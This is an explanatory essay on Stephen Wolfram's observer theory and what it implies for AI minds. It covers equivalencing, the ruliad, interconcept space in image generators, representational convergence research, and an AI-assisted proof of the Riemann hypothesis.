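# Stephen Wolfram's "Observer Theory" and what it implies for AI minds

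## What an observer does in Wolfram's theory

Observer theory is Stephen Wolfram's attempt at a general account of what it means to observe something. Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, runs the software company Wolfram Research. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, in *Stephen Wolfram*, credits him with the mathematical software Mathematica and with major contributions to the study of cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that change colour step by step under a fixed rule. He set out the theory in a long, informal essay in December 2023. Its central idea is that observing means treating many different states of the world as the same, so that what remains fits in a finite mind. AI is peripheral to that essay, which uses neural networks to illustrate how a brain might do this. But if what a mind perceives depends on which states it treats as the same, a mind that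 groups states differently will perceive a different world. Wolfram applies this idea to AIs in other essays.

*Observer Theory* starts from a comparison with computing. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape under a fixed table of rules, which gave mathematicians a single model of computation that applies whatever the hardware. Wolfram thinks observation can have a general model of the same kind, one that would fit an eye as well as a pressure gauge. With such a model, we could work out what an observer will perceive from its capabilities and assumptions, without knowing the details of its inner workings.

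### The ideas he builds on

Most of the vocabulary is older than the essay. A process is computationally irreducible if, in general, the only way to find its outcome is to run every step. In *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, Wolfram (2003) gives Earth's orbit as a contrasting example, since a formula can give Earth's position in a million years without tracing a million orbits. Many processes seem to have no such formula. *A New Kind of Science* (Wolfram, 2002) compares three cellular automata. Two fall into simple repetition, so anyone can work out a distant row without drawing the rows before it. The third appears to be irreducible, so that the only way to find row 1,000 is to produce the first 999.

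Even an irreducible process has regularities that let an observer predict part of its behaviour by a shortcut. Wolfram calls these pockets of reducibility, and without them no finite mind could predict anything. His usual example is air. Following every molecule in a room is hopeless, but temperature and pressure obey simple laws, which Wolfram treats as a pocket within the molecules' irreducible motion (*What Is Consciousness?*, 2021). He says every irreducible process must contain infinitely many such pockets (*What Ultimately Is There?*, 2026).

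Wolfram expects irreducibility nearly everywhere because of his Principle of Computational Equivalence. He claims that there is essentially one highest level of computational sophistication, and that almost every process that does not look obviously simple has reached it. Part of his evidence is that very simple systems can be universal, meaning that with the right starting state they can carry out any computation. In his view the computation in a storm is as sophisticated as the computation in a brain, and he says that the weather "has a mind of its own", though one whose purposes have nothing to do with ours. If the principle is right, a scientist's brain or computer is in general no more sophisticated than the system the scientist is trying to predict, so it cannot work out what the system will do before the system does it. The principle is a conjecture. Wolfram calls it partly a law of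 nature, partly an abstract fact and partly a definition, and in the same book he grants that some aspect of it could turn out to be wrong.

The last concept is the ruliad, Wolfram's name for the combined result of running all possible computations in all possible ways. The Wolfram Institute's *The Concept of the Ruliad* (2021) includes a miniature version that uses only multiplication. It starts from 1, multiplies by every whole number, then does the same to each result, and so on. One path runs 1, 2, 6 and another runs 1, 3, 6, so the two paths join at 6. The full ruliad uses every possible rule instead of just multiplication, every possible starting state and an endless number of steps. Its structure comes from the joins, which connect histories that would otherwise be unrelated. Wolfram hypothesizes that the ruliad underlies the physical universe and that observers are part of it. In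 *Ruliology* (2023), Rickles, Elshatlawy and Arsiwalla ask, among other questions, what kind of object that makes the ruliad.

### From many states to one

The clearest example of an observer in *Observer Theory* is a piston pushed by a gas. Each molecule that hits the piston's face transfers a tiny amount of momentum and dents the face slightly at the atomic scale. But the forces holding the piston together are much stronger than those associated with the gas molecules, so the piston moves as one rigid body and the separate hits add up to a single push. An immense number of molecular arrangements would have produced the same push. Wolfram generalizes from this that an observer needs more coupling and coherence within itself than with the thing it observes.

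A brain recognising a cat begins in a similar way. Light reaches the retina, receptor cells turn it into electrical signals, and layers of neurons process the signals. The network of neurons then settles into an attractor, rather than arriving at a total. An attractor is an end state that a system reaches from many different starting states. A huge variety of images lead to "cat", and a huge variety of others lead to "no cat". A small change in the image usually makes no difference, but it can change the result near the border between the two groups. Wolfram thinks artificial neural networks give a pretty good idea of how this works in the brain. Once the brain has recognised the cat, it goes on to think about the cat rather than the pixels.

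A small invented example shows how much detail is lost. Suppose eleven sensors are each either on or off, and a device reports whichever state the majority are in. The sensors can form 2¹¹ = 2,048 patterns. Eleven is odd, so there are no ties, and switching every sensor to its opposite turns any "on" majority into an "off" majority. Each report therefore covers exactly half the patterns, or 1,024, and the device reduces eleven bits of information to one. If one randomly chosen sensor flips in a randomly chosen pattern, the report stays the same about three times in four. It changes only at the border between the two reports, when the vote stood at six to five and the flipped sensor was on the winning side.

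Brains may work in a similar way. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), Wolfram estimates that perhaps a billion neurons are firing at any moment. He says all this activity feeds into structures low in the brain that in effect "take a majority vote" a few times a second on what to do next.

Wolfram gives two answers to whether the eleven-sensor device is an observer. His fuller definition requires a subsystem in which many external states lead to the same internal state, and which also has "rich dynamics" that in effect operate only on the internal states. The voting device fails this test because nothing happens in it after the vote, and the piston presumably fails too. Elsewhere in the essay, he says that any system that does enough equivalencing, his word for treating many different states as the same, is as good as an observer because it can serve as the front end for a mind. The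 fuller definition is more useful, because the looser one counts every bathroom scale as an observer, which makes it hard to say what the word adds.

### Merging too much, and merging without loss

Wolfram sees "a certain duality between computation and observation", in which computation generates new states and observation merges existing ones. In the multiplication example, reaching 6 by two routes is computation, and treating the two results as the same number is observation. Observation also involves computation, because the physical process that merges the states is itself a computation.

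The merging also needs explaining, because typical physics is reversible. Two molecules that bounce off each other could equally well run through the collision backwards, so states that start out different should stay different. Wolfram offers two explanations. The system may be open, so that the details radiate away into the surroundings. Or the states may remain distinct but grow so complicated that an observer with limited computing power cannot tell them apart and treats them as one. In the second case, the gas loses no details and only the observer merges the states. Wolfram's account of physical law relies heavily on this second explanation.

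An observer can also merge too much. If the voting device reported "on" whatever the sensors did, all 2,048 patterns would produce the same output, and nobody could learn anything from it. If it passed on every pattern separately, the mind receiving them would still have to handle all 2,048. So the amount of compression has to suit the capacity of that mind. Wolfram adds that a mind must process more information internally than it takes in, since a system that only receives input does not think about what it sees. He also sees a benefit in limits, arguing that a mind without them would have no coherent self.

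Perception and measurement permanently lose detail. For example, nobody can recover the positions of the molecules from a pressure reading. What Wolfram calls analysis is closer to lossless compression. An analyst looks for a short program that generates an intricate nested pattern, and anyone who has the program can reproduce the pattern exactly. Analysis treats different possible generating rules as equivalent, whereas perception does this with different possible inputs. Analysis is also much harder, because getting from a rule to its pattern can take an irreducible amount of computation, and getting from a pattern back to its rule can take even more.

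Wolfram had been working on this distinction for two decades. He names as a precursor chapter 10 of *A New Kind of Science*, "Processes of Perception and Analysis", which predates his idea of the ruliad. One example in the chapter is a picture of many thousands of black and white cells, which a viewer sums up at a glance as an array of repeated diamonds. Every standard method of perception and analysis fails on other pictures in the chapter, although very simple procedures produced them. Wolfram doubts that even an alien intelligence could look at them and see how simple the procedure was. He also complains that scientists usually treat perception as if it were infinitely powerful and could therefore be ignored, and he wants them to study it as a process in its own right.

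### What an observation costs

If observing is a process, it takes time and elements to carry out. The standard formalism of quantum mechanics leaves this out, since it treats a measurement as a single act with no internal workings. Wolfram would like to count the steps and elements in an observation the way computer scientists count the steps in a program. To do that he needs to know when an observation is over, which is difficult because the stresses from one volley of molecules have to die away in the piston before it is ready for the next, and a brain never reaches a final thought. He admits a circularity here, since deciding that an observation has finished also takes an observer. His model is the formal theory of computation. Real computers keep running, but theorists learn a lot by studying computations that halt and give an answer.

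Wolfram's most striking application of this idea is to quantum computers. On his account, a quantum computer in effect performs many computations in parallel on separate branches of history. An observer with a single thread of experience has to merge the branches to find out what happened, with a merging to undo every branching. The effort of observing would then be at least comparable to the effort the parallelism had saved. Taken at face value, this would remove much of the advantage people hope to get from quantum computers. It is hard to know how much weight to give the argument, because reading a quantum computer's final state takes little effort in the standard theory, and Wolfram offers a plausibility argument rather than a proof. He expects someone to build a complexity theory for observation, which might settle the matter, but the essay does not contain one.

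### Observers like us, and the laws of physics

Wolfram's larger claims concern what he calls observers like us, which have two defining features. They are computationally bounded, meaning they do only a tiny amount of computation compared with the world they observe. They also believe that they persist through time with a single thread of experience, even though the material they are made of keeps changing. Boundedness is consistent with the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which concerns how sophisticated a computation is rather than how much of it there is. A brain can do computation as sophisticated as a thunderstorm's while doing far less of it.

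Wolfram claims that the three core laws of twentieth-century physics (the Second Law of thermodynamics, general relativity and quantum mechanics) inevitably follow from these two features and the structure of the ruliad. The claim grew out of his Physics Project, which models space as a huge network of discrete "atoms of space" that simple rules keep rewriting.

The argument is easiest to follow for the Second Law, according to which disorder in an isolated system tends to increase. If gas molecules start in an orderly arrangement, their motion soon looks random to a bounded observer, who cannot trace it because it is irreducible. An observer with unlimited computing power could decode the motion at any later time and recover the order in it. To that observer, the gas would not seem to become more random, and there would be no Second Law. Wolfram therefore concludes that the law "emerges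 because of us", though most people would consider it a fact about gases.

Wolfram gives a similar account of space. A bounded observer cannot follow individual atoms of space, so it perceives a smooth continuum. Because the observer also assumes its own persistence, it joins one moment to the next, and Wolfram argues that the large-scale behaviour it perceives must then obey Einstein's equations. In the 2021 essay, the derivation also assumes what he calls causal invariance, which means that the pattern of which events depend on which is the same regardless of the order in which the network's rewritings take place. According to the Wolfram Institute essay, the structure of the ruliad seems to guarantee causal invariance. The uncertainty matters because the two features of the observer would not be enough for the derivation without it.

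The rules can usually apply to the network in many places at once. Each choice of where to apply them starts a different history, and histories can merge again if they reach the same state. An observer is part of the network, so it branches too. But observers like us treat their experience as a single thread, so they group neighbouring branches together. Wolfram identifies the resulting description with quantum mechanics.

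All of this is Wolfram's claim, and critics dispute the derivations. He acknowledges that he cannot yet say why space has three dimensions, and *Observer Theory* leaves the Standard Model of particle physics, with its particular numerical values, for future work. He guesses that many such facts will follow from further features of observers like us that nobody has yet made explicit.

### Mathematicians and rocks

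An observer can also observe something abstract, such as mathematics. Wolfram imagines all possible axioms for mathematics, and every theorem that follows from them, as one network, and he treats a mathematician as an observer who samples it. Mathematicians rarely work at the level of formal axioms. They reason about real numbers without asking how to construct them, and so treat many different constructions as the same thing. Wolfram compares this to describing a fluid without mentioning its molecules.

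Wolfram suggests that if mathematicians are bounded observers, they may not be free to adopt whatever axioms they like, and some questions that the usual axioms leave open could have definite answers for any observer like us. His example is the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinity lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. The standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. This is only a suggestion so far, and Wolfram does not say whether the hypothesis would be true or false for such observers. He still gives the human observer a central place in mathematics. In *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?*, Wolfram (2026) responds to a run of AI solutions to mathematical problems by arguing that the core of pure mathematics is the human imagination that guides which questions to ask.

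Ordinary words come about through the same kind of merging. Each rock a person looks at presumably sets off a different pattern of firing in the brain. Wolfram supposes that all these patterns lead to one attractor, and that the word "rock" is a label for it. Boundedness makes people reduce the world to a limited stock of words, and the belief in persistence lets a word keep its meaning from one day to the next. Words also let people pass thoughts to one another, and they change the world they describe. People who have the word "chair" find it easier to think about chairs, so they put more chairs in their surroundings, which then become easier to describe with their existing words.

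Wolfram estimates that human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words. He thinks it would be circular to infer from this that there are roughly 30,000 kinds of thing to talk about, because people invented words for the parts of the world they already cared about. They could also have named every detailed pattern that clouds make, but they never felt the need.

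## Whether AIs are observers, and whether their concepts differ from ours

Two short remarks near the end of *Observer Theory* bear on AI minds. In one, Wolfram writes that neural networks trained on human experience have turned out to be "somewhat faithful models" of what human minds do, so researchers can use them as "a fairly detailed proxy for observers like us". He has in mind experiments such as building a neural network whose computation branches and merges, and using it to study how an observer copes with quantum mechanics. In the other, he lists a dog, an ant colony, a computer and an ocean as things whose inner experience people do not have. He thinks people can usually do no better than describe them in human terms.

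Neither remark is a claim that an AI is an observer. A proxy only has to resemble the original in the respects under study, as a crash-test dummy does. Wolfram also doubts that anyone could determine from outside whether a system is an observer, since that would require experiencing the world as the system does. But researchers can check whether a system has the structure he describes.

### Checking a language model against the definition

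Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are the obvious candidates for AI observers. In his 2025 essay on bigger brains, Wolfram says their basic operation is notably similar to his description of a brain. A model passes the text in its context window (all the text it can use at one time) through many layers of artificial neurons. The process ends with "something like a majority vote" on which token (a word or part of a word) to produce next.

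A huge number of different texts lead to the same next token, so a language model does merge inputs. Wolfram's fuller definition also requires the later processing to work, in effect, only on the merged states. But a typical language model keeps a separate record of every token in its context window and uses those records whenever it produces another token. Halfway through an answer, it can still draw on the exact wording of the question. It therefore merges inputs less thoroughly than brains do in Wolfram's account, and whether it meets his definition depends on how strictly one reads "in effect".

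A language model can perform billions of arithmetic operations to produce one token, and each token then becomes part of the next input. Wolfram points out that brains have a similar loop, and that the loop is limited in both cases. In an October 2025 livestream, he described much of what goes on inside a language model as "lumps of irreducible computation" with no good human explanation. This computation stops when the reply is finished. Between requests the model is a stored file, so if it is an observer at all, it is one only while it runs.

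A language model is clearly computationally bounded, because its network has a fixed number of neurons and does far less computation than the air molecules in the building that houses it. It also has a single thread of output, because its output format is one token after another. Wolfram suspects that brains came to produce a single stream of decisions because an animal cannot walk in two directions at once, and that this is closely connected to why people speak in a one-dimensional sequence of words.

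Persistence is harder to judge, because Wolfram's criterion is that the observer believes it persists. In *Observer Theory* this amounts to treating one's own successive states as the same, and he concedes that the definition looks circular, since it already takes an observer to do that. A chatbot will say "I" consistently through a long conversation, but it learned to do so from human writing, so this is weak evidence that it believes it persists. Wolfram also notes that brains mix learning with thinking, whereas current language models learn first and think later. Conversations leave the trained network unchanged. One could say that the network persists, or that each conversation is a short-lived observer of its own. The same network can hold thousands of conversations at once, and Wolfram's criteria do not settle whether to count the network or each conversation as the observer.

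Wolfram says that a flock of birds, an ant colony or a human society can behave, seen from outside, as an observer like us, because many individual situations lead to one collective decision. He does not apply this to large teams of AI agents working in parallel, but it extends easily to them. Each agent has its own thread, and the team acts as a single observer to the extent that something, such as a coordinating agent, merges the results into one decision. A team that never merges its results is closer to what Wolfram calls a multiway mind, which has several threads of experience at once.

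Wolfram thinks people have to package their thoughts in words because every brain is different, so brains could not coordinate reliably by sending each other raw patterns of neural firing. Copies of one AI model, however, have identical networks. An engineer could in principle move a pattern of activity from one copy to another and have it work in the same way, or split one agent into two that share a past. Today's AI agents mostly exchange text when working together, but this is a design choice.

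### The image-generator experiment

A system can qualify as an observer and still divide up the world much as people do. Wolfram's most concrete attempt to show what a different division might look like is *Generative AI Space and the Mental Imagery of Alien Minds* (July 2023), which uses a network that turns descriptions into pictures. The network learned what pictures look like from a few billion images on the web. It starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step to produce a picture that fits a description such as "a cat in a party hat".

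Inside such a network, lists of numbers stand for images and descriptions. Wolfram's set-up used a space of possibilities with 2,304 dimensions, in which "cat" is one point and "dog" another. He could pick any other point and see what image the network produced. When he moved outwards from the point for a cat in a party hat, the cats became stranger and then disappeared, though the hat sometimes remained. Further out there were only abstract patterns. He calls the region of recognisable cats "cat island" and the area between such islands "interconcept space", meaning the possible outputs that people have no words for.

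Points chosen at random in interconcept space mostly gave fairly uniform textures. Some pictures seemed to be of something Wolfram could not identify. The most common recognisable elements were people, often in pairs or groups and with faces that looked wrong. There were also many headless torsos, presumably because the training images included a lot of fashion photography.

Wolfram estimates, without giving a derivation, that each island fills perhaps 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ of the whole space, or roughly 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. The fraction is so small mostly because the space has 2,304 dimensions. Halving a circle's radius leaves a quarter of its area, and halving a ball's radius leaves an eighth of its volume. In 2,304 dimensions, volume is proportional to the radius raised to the power 2,304. If the island and the whole space are both balls, the ratio of their radii, r, satisfies r²³⁰⁴ = 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰, so r is about 0.55 and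 the island is more than half as wide as the space. Even an island 99 per cent as wide as the space would fill less than one ten-billionth of its volume.

Almost any region looks negligible by volume in a space with so many dimensions, so the figure is poor evidence that human concepts cover only a tiny part of what is worth having concepts for. Even so, Wolfram repeated it in 2026. In 2023 it had been the share of the space filled by one island, but now it was the share that familiar concepts as a whole might span. This change makes the figure look like a measure of human ignorance, though it hardly affects the arithmetic, since 30,000 islands of that size would still fill only about 10⁻⁵⁹⁶ of the space.

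The network learned from pictures that people had chosen to put online, and Wolfram describes the resulting interconcept space as "human-aligned", anchored to human concepts and extending around them. The images between the islands are therefore unnamed human material. Wolfram points out that mosaic makers were producing nested patterns in the early 1200s, yet nobody seems to have discussed such patterns systematically until the idea of fractals arrived in the late twentieth century. Perhaps a few of the nameless images also deserve a name, but the experiment offers no way to tell which.

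### Alien networks or broken ones

In the other half of the experiment, Wolfram altered the network itself. It has 391 modules, which together contain nearly a billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts. He went through the modules one at a time, setting all of that module's weights to zero and asking for a cat in a party hat. In quite a few cases, little changed beyond the cat's expression. In others, the cat changed position, the drawing style changed, or the picture had a definite structure but no cat. Zeroing the first or the last module produced pure noise. For the most part, he saw no obvious connection between a module's position in the network and the effect of zeroing it.

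He then disabled more and more modules at once. After the cat disappeared, the images grew steadily less familiar until they looked random or nearly blank. Filling modules with random weights had broadly similar effects. He also mixed randomness into every weight in the network, one per cent at a time, and the cat faded in much the same way on each of three runs.

Some of the changes were sudden even when Wolfram adjusted the weights smoothly. He explains this with a much simpler rule, which keeps replacing a number x with ax(1 − x). When a is 2.9, almost any starting value between 0 and 1 leads to about 0.66. When a is 3.1, the results eventually alternate between about 0.56 and 0.76. The switch from one final value to two happens at exactly a = 3. In the same way, a small change to a network can abruptly change the attractors it settles into.

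The altered networks that Wolfram describes as alien minds could at least as naturally be called damaged. He himself compares the alterations to strokes, tumours and drugs. A mind with unfamiliar concepts would presumably use them for something, such as predicting events or choosing what to do. Nobody trained the altered networks to do anything with their new weights, and there is no sign that they do anything well. Another problem is that humans judged by eye whether a picture still contained a cat. Wolfram suggests that a specially trained classifier would do better, but one trained on human captions would have much the same bias.

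The experiment offers a way to study how a concept breaks down, because researchers can change a network by known amounts and record when people stop recognising the results. A better way to look for alien concepts would be to train an undamaged network on unfamiliar material and test whether it performs well using categories that people do not recognise.

### Millions of unnamed concepts

Wolfram has a better argument in the 2025 essay, because it concerns networks in working order. Suppose a researcher feeds a network many inputs, records the pattern of activity in one layer each time, and plots each pattern as a point in a space. The points typically form clusters. Wolfram calls them "emergent concepts" and says today's networks can easily have millions of them. Most have no match among the 30,000 or so common words of a human language.

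The two numbers measure different things, though, because words are what people say to each other, whereas the clusters are inside the network. A fairer comparison would be with all the groupings inside a brain, including those people never put into words. Most people can tell apart many faces and voices they could not describe, and Wolfram himself writes of an "ocean of unconscious neural activity" beneath conscious thought. People also combine words. Wolfram expects a mind with a larger vocabulary to say in one word what now takes a phrase, as technical jargon does, so some of the extra concepts may be ones people can already express in phrases.

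Wolfram himself also questions whether the clusters are useful abstractions or "incidental examples of compression" with no connection to anything else. Each layer of a network passes its results to the next, so the network will use a cluster whether or not it means anything elsewhere. He cares whether the concept is useful outside that one place in the network.

He does not propose a test, but one could check whether the same unnamed cluster keeps appearing in networks that different people trained separately. If it does, it probably corresponds to something in the data rather than an accident of one network's wiring. Labelling the clusters is less reliable. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside networks, often label a cluster by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, and this works best when people already have a word for what those inputs share.

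### Do separate networks arrive at the same concepts?

Research on whether networks resemble one another has grown quickly since 2024, when Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. They suggested that networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks grow and improve, even when one learned from pictures and another from text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the proposed endpoint as an ideal representation of the statistical structure of the world. According to *The Platonic Brain* (2026), representations would converge because fewer of them can satisfy all the demands on a model as it learns from more varied tasks and data. If the hypothesis is right, Wolfram's picture of minds that see the world in many different ways becomes less likely, at least for capable minds that learn about the same world.

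The usual test measures whether two networks place the same things close together. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 photographs with captions. For each photograph, the researcher finds the ten others that an image network treats as most similar. The researcher then finds the ten captions that a language model treats as most similar to that photograph's caption, and counts how many of them belong to the ten photographs. Two unrelated networks would agree on about 1 per cent of these neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues found that agreement between vision and language models rose as the language models got better, but the best score was only about 0.16 out of 1, which is far above chance but still leaves most of the neighbours different. They left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference in how the networks represent things.

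Later work has narrowed the claim. When Gröger and colleagues (2026) re-examined the evidence in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, agreement about near neighbours held up better than agreement about the overall arrangement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes the conclusion that convergence is local. It argues that the earlier comparison changed two things at once, either of which could explain a difference between the scores. The local measure was based on which items are related, while the global measures depended on the numerical geometry of the whole representation.

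What matters for observer theory is agreement about which items belong together, and two networks can group items alike while storing them at quite different distances. The agreement that has held up so far is therefore evidence against the idea that every network forms its own categories. It does not show that the categories are identical, and a score like 0.16 is easily compatible with the existence of Wolfram's unnamed concepts.

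Networks could resemble each other without resembling people, so other researchers compare them with brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* argues that if larger and more capable models are approaching an ideal representation, and brains share it, then size and capability should also predict how well a model matches brain activity. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) makes the case for such a match across models of different kinds, sizes and stages of training, and likens it to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species develop similar features. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) extends the case to speakers of different languages, which suggests that the overlap concerns meaning as well as the words of one language. The match may still be partial, as *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*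 (2026) describes it as selective in its title.

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues against the stronger forms of the idea that perceptual systems are all converging on one universal representation. "Umwelt" is a biologist's term for the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it. The paper accepts that many networks closely resemble one another and the human brain, despite different designs, training goals and types of input. But it argues that perceptual systems also differ in systematic ways, which they should not do if they were all converging.

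Nearly all the networks in these comparisons learned from material made by people, and researchers usually compare them using photographs and sentences that people also made. Such tests measure agreement on and around Wolfram's islands and provide very little evidence about interconcept space, where two networks might agree closely or not at all. Shared training material could also account for much of the resemblance to humans, even if networks have no tendency to converge on a single best description of the world.

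Wolfram gives reasons to expect bigger differences in a system with senses unlike ours. An animal that relied on smell would live in a space of odours with probably several hundred dimensions, compared with three for human colour vision. A system that sensed only flowing fluid might have little use for the concept of an object. What a system can do also matters. People never managed to fly quadcopters, small drones with four rotors, until digital controllers took over most of the adjustments, because there were too many to make at once. A network that learned to fly one from its own sensor readings might rely on distinctions no pilot has needed to make.

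## How far humans and AIs could understand each other

Wolfram expects people and AIs to understand each other only in part. He explains this using what he calls rulial space, in which every mind has a position in the ruliad and similar minds lie close together. He places human minds mostly near one another, animal minds further away, and more alien minds further still. Because every brain is different, thoughts have to pass between minds as words, which each listener turns into their own brain activity.

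Wolfram compares communication between minds to movement. He says it is a non-trivial fact of physics that anything can travel from one place to another without changing. Particles do this in physical space, and he suggests that concepts, usually packaged as words, do the same in rulial space. The comparison is loose, because an electron that crosses a room is still exactly an electron, whereas a word may mean something slightly different to each listener. Wolfram accepts that concepts never transfer precisely, but he expects the transfer to become more accurate, up to a point, as people say more.

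Shared experience makes understanding much easier. Wolfram thinks two brains that describe the world with different basic concepts, such as different basic colours, should still be able to translate between them if both learned from ordinary human experience in similar surroundings. He adds that people's words stay aligned only because people keep talking to each other. A cat is biologically much closer to us than a chatbot is, yet the chatbot is far easier to talk to, presumably because it learned from human writing. A concept that an AI did not get from people would be harder to translate.

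### The translator argument

In July 2023 Wolfram asked whether people could simply "train a translator" for anything in an AI's output that they do not understand. He answered that at some level they must be able to, because the Principle of Computational Equivalence implies that the ruliad is fundamentally uniform. But the translator would probably have to do an irreducible amount of computation, which no mind like ours could carry out. He therefore does not expect a general translator, but he does expect some features to come through, because irreducible processes always contain pockets of reducibility that a translator could use as shortcuts.

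The claim that a translation exists rests on the idea that sufficiently sophisticated systems can imitate one another, given the right encoding. This implies very little about meaning, because imitation reproduces the steps of a computation, and a person can reproduce steps without understanding them. With enough patience, someone could work through a chess program's instructions on paper and play brilliant moves without knowing why they were good.

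Wolfram nearly concedes this. In 2025 he wrote that there must ultimately be a correspondence between different areas of knowledge, but that it may hold only at an "atomic" or "formal" level, far below the descriptions brains normally use. A translation at that level could be complete and accurate but still impossible to understand, just as nobody could follow a novel's plot from a list of the position of every speck of ink in it.

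Wolfram's claim about irreducible work is also weaker than it looks. Irreducibility limits how well anyone can predict a process, but people can understand a colleague's idea without being able to predict the colleague's next thought. A computer could also do the long computation needed for translation, which would help people if the result was short and used ideas they already had. He also argues that any system that does brain-like work, reducing a lot of input to a few decisions, has to rely on pockets of reducibility. A working AI should therefore be easier to translate than a program picked at random.

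In *Who Can Understand the Proof?* (2025), Wolfram warns that pockets of computational reducibility may not involve any features of a system that people care about. Even if people are bound to understand some of an AI's thinking, it may not be the part they need.

### Two observers of the same sensors

Two observers can fail to understand each other even when the computation involved is trivial, although Wolfram's argument treats computation as the obstacle. In an invented example, two devices read the eleven on-off sensors described earlier. One reports whether a majority are on, and the other reports whether the number on is even or odd. Each report from the second device covers 1,024 patterns, so it compresses exactly as much as the majority device.

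Suppose the second device reports "even". A majority are on if 6, 8 or 10 are on, which happens in 462 + 165 + 11 = 638 of the 1,024 even patterns. The best guess is therefore that the majority device reports "on", which is right about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. If the second device reports "odd", the best guess is "off", with the same success rate. The even-or-odd report supplies only about 0.04 of the one bit of information needed to know the majority.

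More computing power cannot improve on 62 per cent, because the missing detail is not in the report. But anyone who can see the sensors can work out both reports in seconds. A translator's success depends on what it has access to, so researchers who can inspect a network's internal activity have an advantage over users who see only its answers.

A third device that counts how many sensors are on could give each of the other devices a correct report in that device's own terms. If it counts eight, for example, it could report to one that the majority are on and to the other that the number is even. It could not convey the exact count to either of them in a single report.

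### Larger minds explaining themselves

Wolfram imagines that a larger mind might use many more concepts than people have. He thinks it could presumably produce a rough "explain-like-I'm-5" version for us, though we might be blind to many of its abstractions. He compares us to a dog listening to people discuss philosophy and catching only the occasional "sit" or "fetch".

A five-year-old who hears a good simplified explanation learns something true. A dog that overhears the word "sit" in a conversation recognises it but mistakes it for a command. People listening to a larger mind could make the same mistake, and recognising a familiar word would make it harder to notice.

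Unlike the dog, people can also add to what they know. Wolfram describes the intellectual history of civilisation as a gradual expansion through rulial space to include ideas that would once have seemed alien. Some ideas are much easier to teach than to discover. For example, universal computation, the idea that one machine can run any program, came late in history but is now quite easy to explain. Other ideas take longer to learn. Wolfram has watched people, himself included, spend months or years on particular cases before they could use a more abstract construct in his programming language, and they could usually move up only one level of abstraction at a time.

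Wolfram suspects that a few things will stay out of reach, such as combinators, which can express any computation using pure structure, with no numbers or named quantities. They are more than a century old, and most people still find them almost impenetrable. He thinks they may be beyond every brain-like system, including those larger than ours.

Wolfram also thinks there is a limit to how far a mind can grow and still have a coherent self. A mind that spanned the whole ruliad, in his words, "becomes nothing" by "being everything". An AI with a point of view must therefore leave out most of the world, as people do. This is only slightly reassuring, because a mind could be vastly larger than ours and still be far from that limit.

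### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematics is a good place to test these ideas, because a computer can check that a proof is correct whether or not anyone understands it. Wolfram's 2025 essay is about a result he found on 29 January 2000, by searching through simple axioms and testing the candidates with automated theorem-proving software. He showed that all of Boolean algebra, the ordinary logic of true and false, follows from a single axiom:

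((a·b)·c)·(a·((a·c)·a)) = c

The dot stands for NAND, an operation that gives "false" if both inputs are true and "true" otherwise. Anyone can confirm that the axiom holds by checking the eight combinations of true and false for a, b and c. Showing that the rest of logic follows from it is much harder. The software's proof has 307 steps, and one intermediate result is 60 symbols long. Wolfram writes that in a quarter of a century nobody, including him, has made much progress in understanding the proof. He means understanding it well enough to follow and reproduce it, and with luck to have an "aha!" moment.

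Even the simple-looking statement a·b = b·a takes 104 steps to prove, and those steps reuse intermediate results. With every intermediate result written out in full, the proof needs 83,314 applications of the original axiom.

Wolfram tried several ways to make the proof readable. He found 49 intermediate results that appeared in every proof in a large set, and let the software assume them. That cut the 104 steps to 51, but the proof did not seem any easier to understand. He shortened the proof of another statement from 56 steps to 9, but the steps were still remarkably hard to follow. The language models of the time did not help. One produced a plausible-looking proof that wrongly assumed NAND gives the same result wherever the brackets go.

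Wolfram concludes that the theorem probably "just happens to be true", with no explanation shorter than the derivation. He calls such a result a black-box theorem, which mathematicians can rely on without knowing why it holds. Nobody has shown that a readable proof is impossible, so his conclusion remains a suspicion. He also notes that mathematicians have tended to find the abstractions they needed eventually, though it often took centuries.

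By September 2026, AI systems were solving well-known open problems, and Wolfram was impatient with talk of handing mathematics over to them. He thinks they are most useful for searching existing human mathematics for ideas and connections, since a person has typically read hundreds of papers and an AI has effectively read millions. He compares this use to his software Mathematica, which took over solving symbolic integrals after 1988 and, he says, let people do higher-level mathematics.

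Wolfram holds that the heart of mathematics is choosing which questions to ask. If so, a proof that people can't read need not diminish the human part of mathematics. But people often find their next question by understanding why the last answer was true, so choosing questions is hard to separate from understanding proofs. Wolfram also ties science to human understanding. In *Future of Science Technology QA* (2026), a livestream from May, he calls it a bridge between everything that is out there and the "thin set of things that we can understand in our minds", so a proof that nobody understands would not provide that bridge.

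### The Riemann hypothesis

The 2025 essay had suggested that the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, might one day enter mathematics as a black box. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct.

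No human has read the whole proof, according to Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026). Alpöge estimates that a version people could read would exceed 250,000 pages. Pagel, also a mathematician, expects the proof to contain new links between branches of mathematics, but nobody knows where they are.

People have already understood part of the argument. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page working guide written with three AI systems, derives the hypothesis from one main inequality about a sum over powers of primes and two further estimates. It then reduces the inequality to thirteen statements in the language of classical number theory, none of which it proves outright. A reader can therefore follow the top-level argument and rely on the computer check for the rest. This fits Wolfram's expectation of partial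 translation quite well. It also suggests that the proof is less alien than the one about NAND, since experts can state so much of it in terms they already use.

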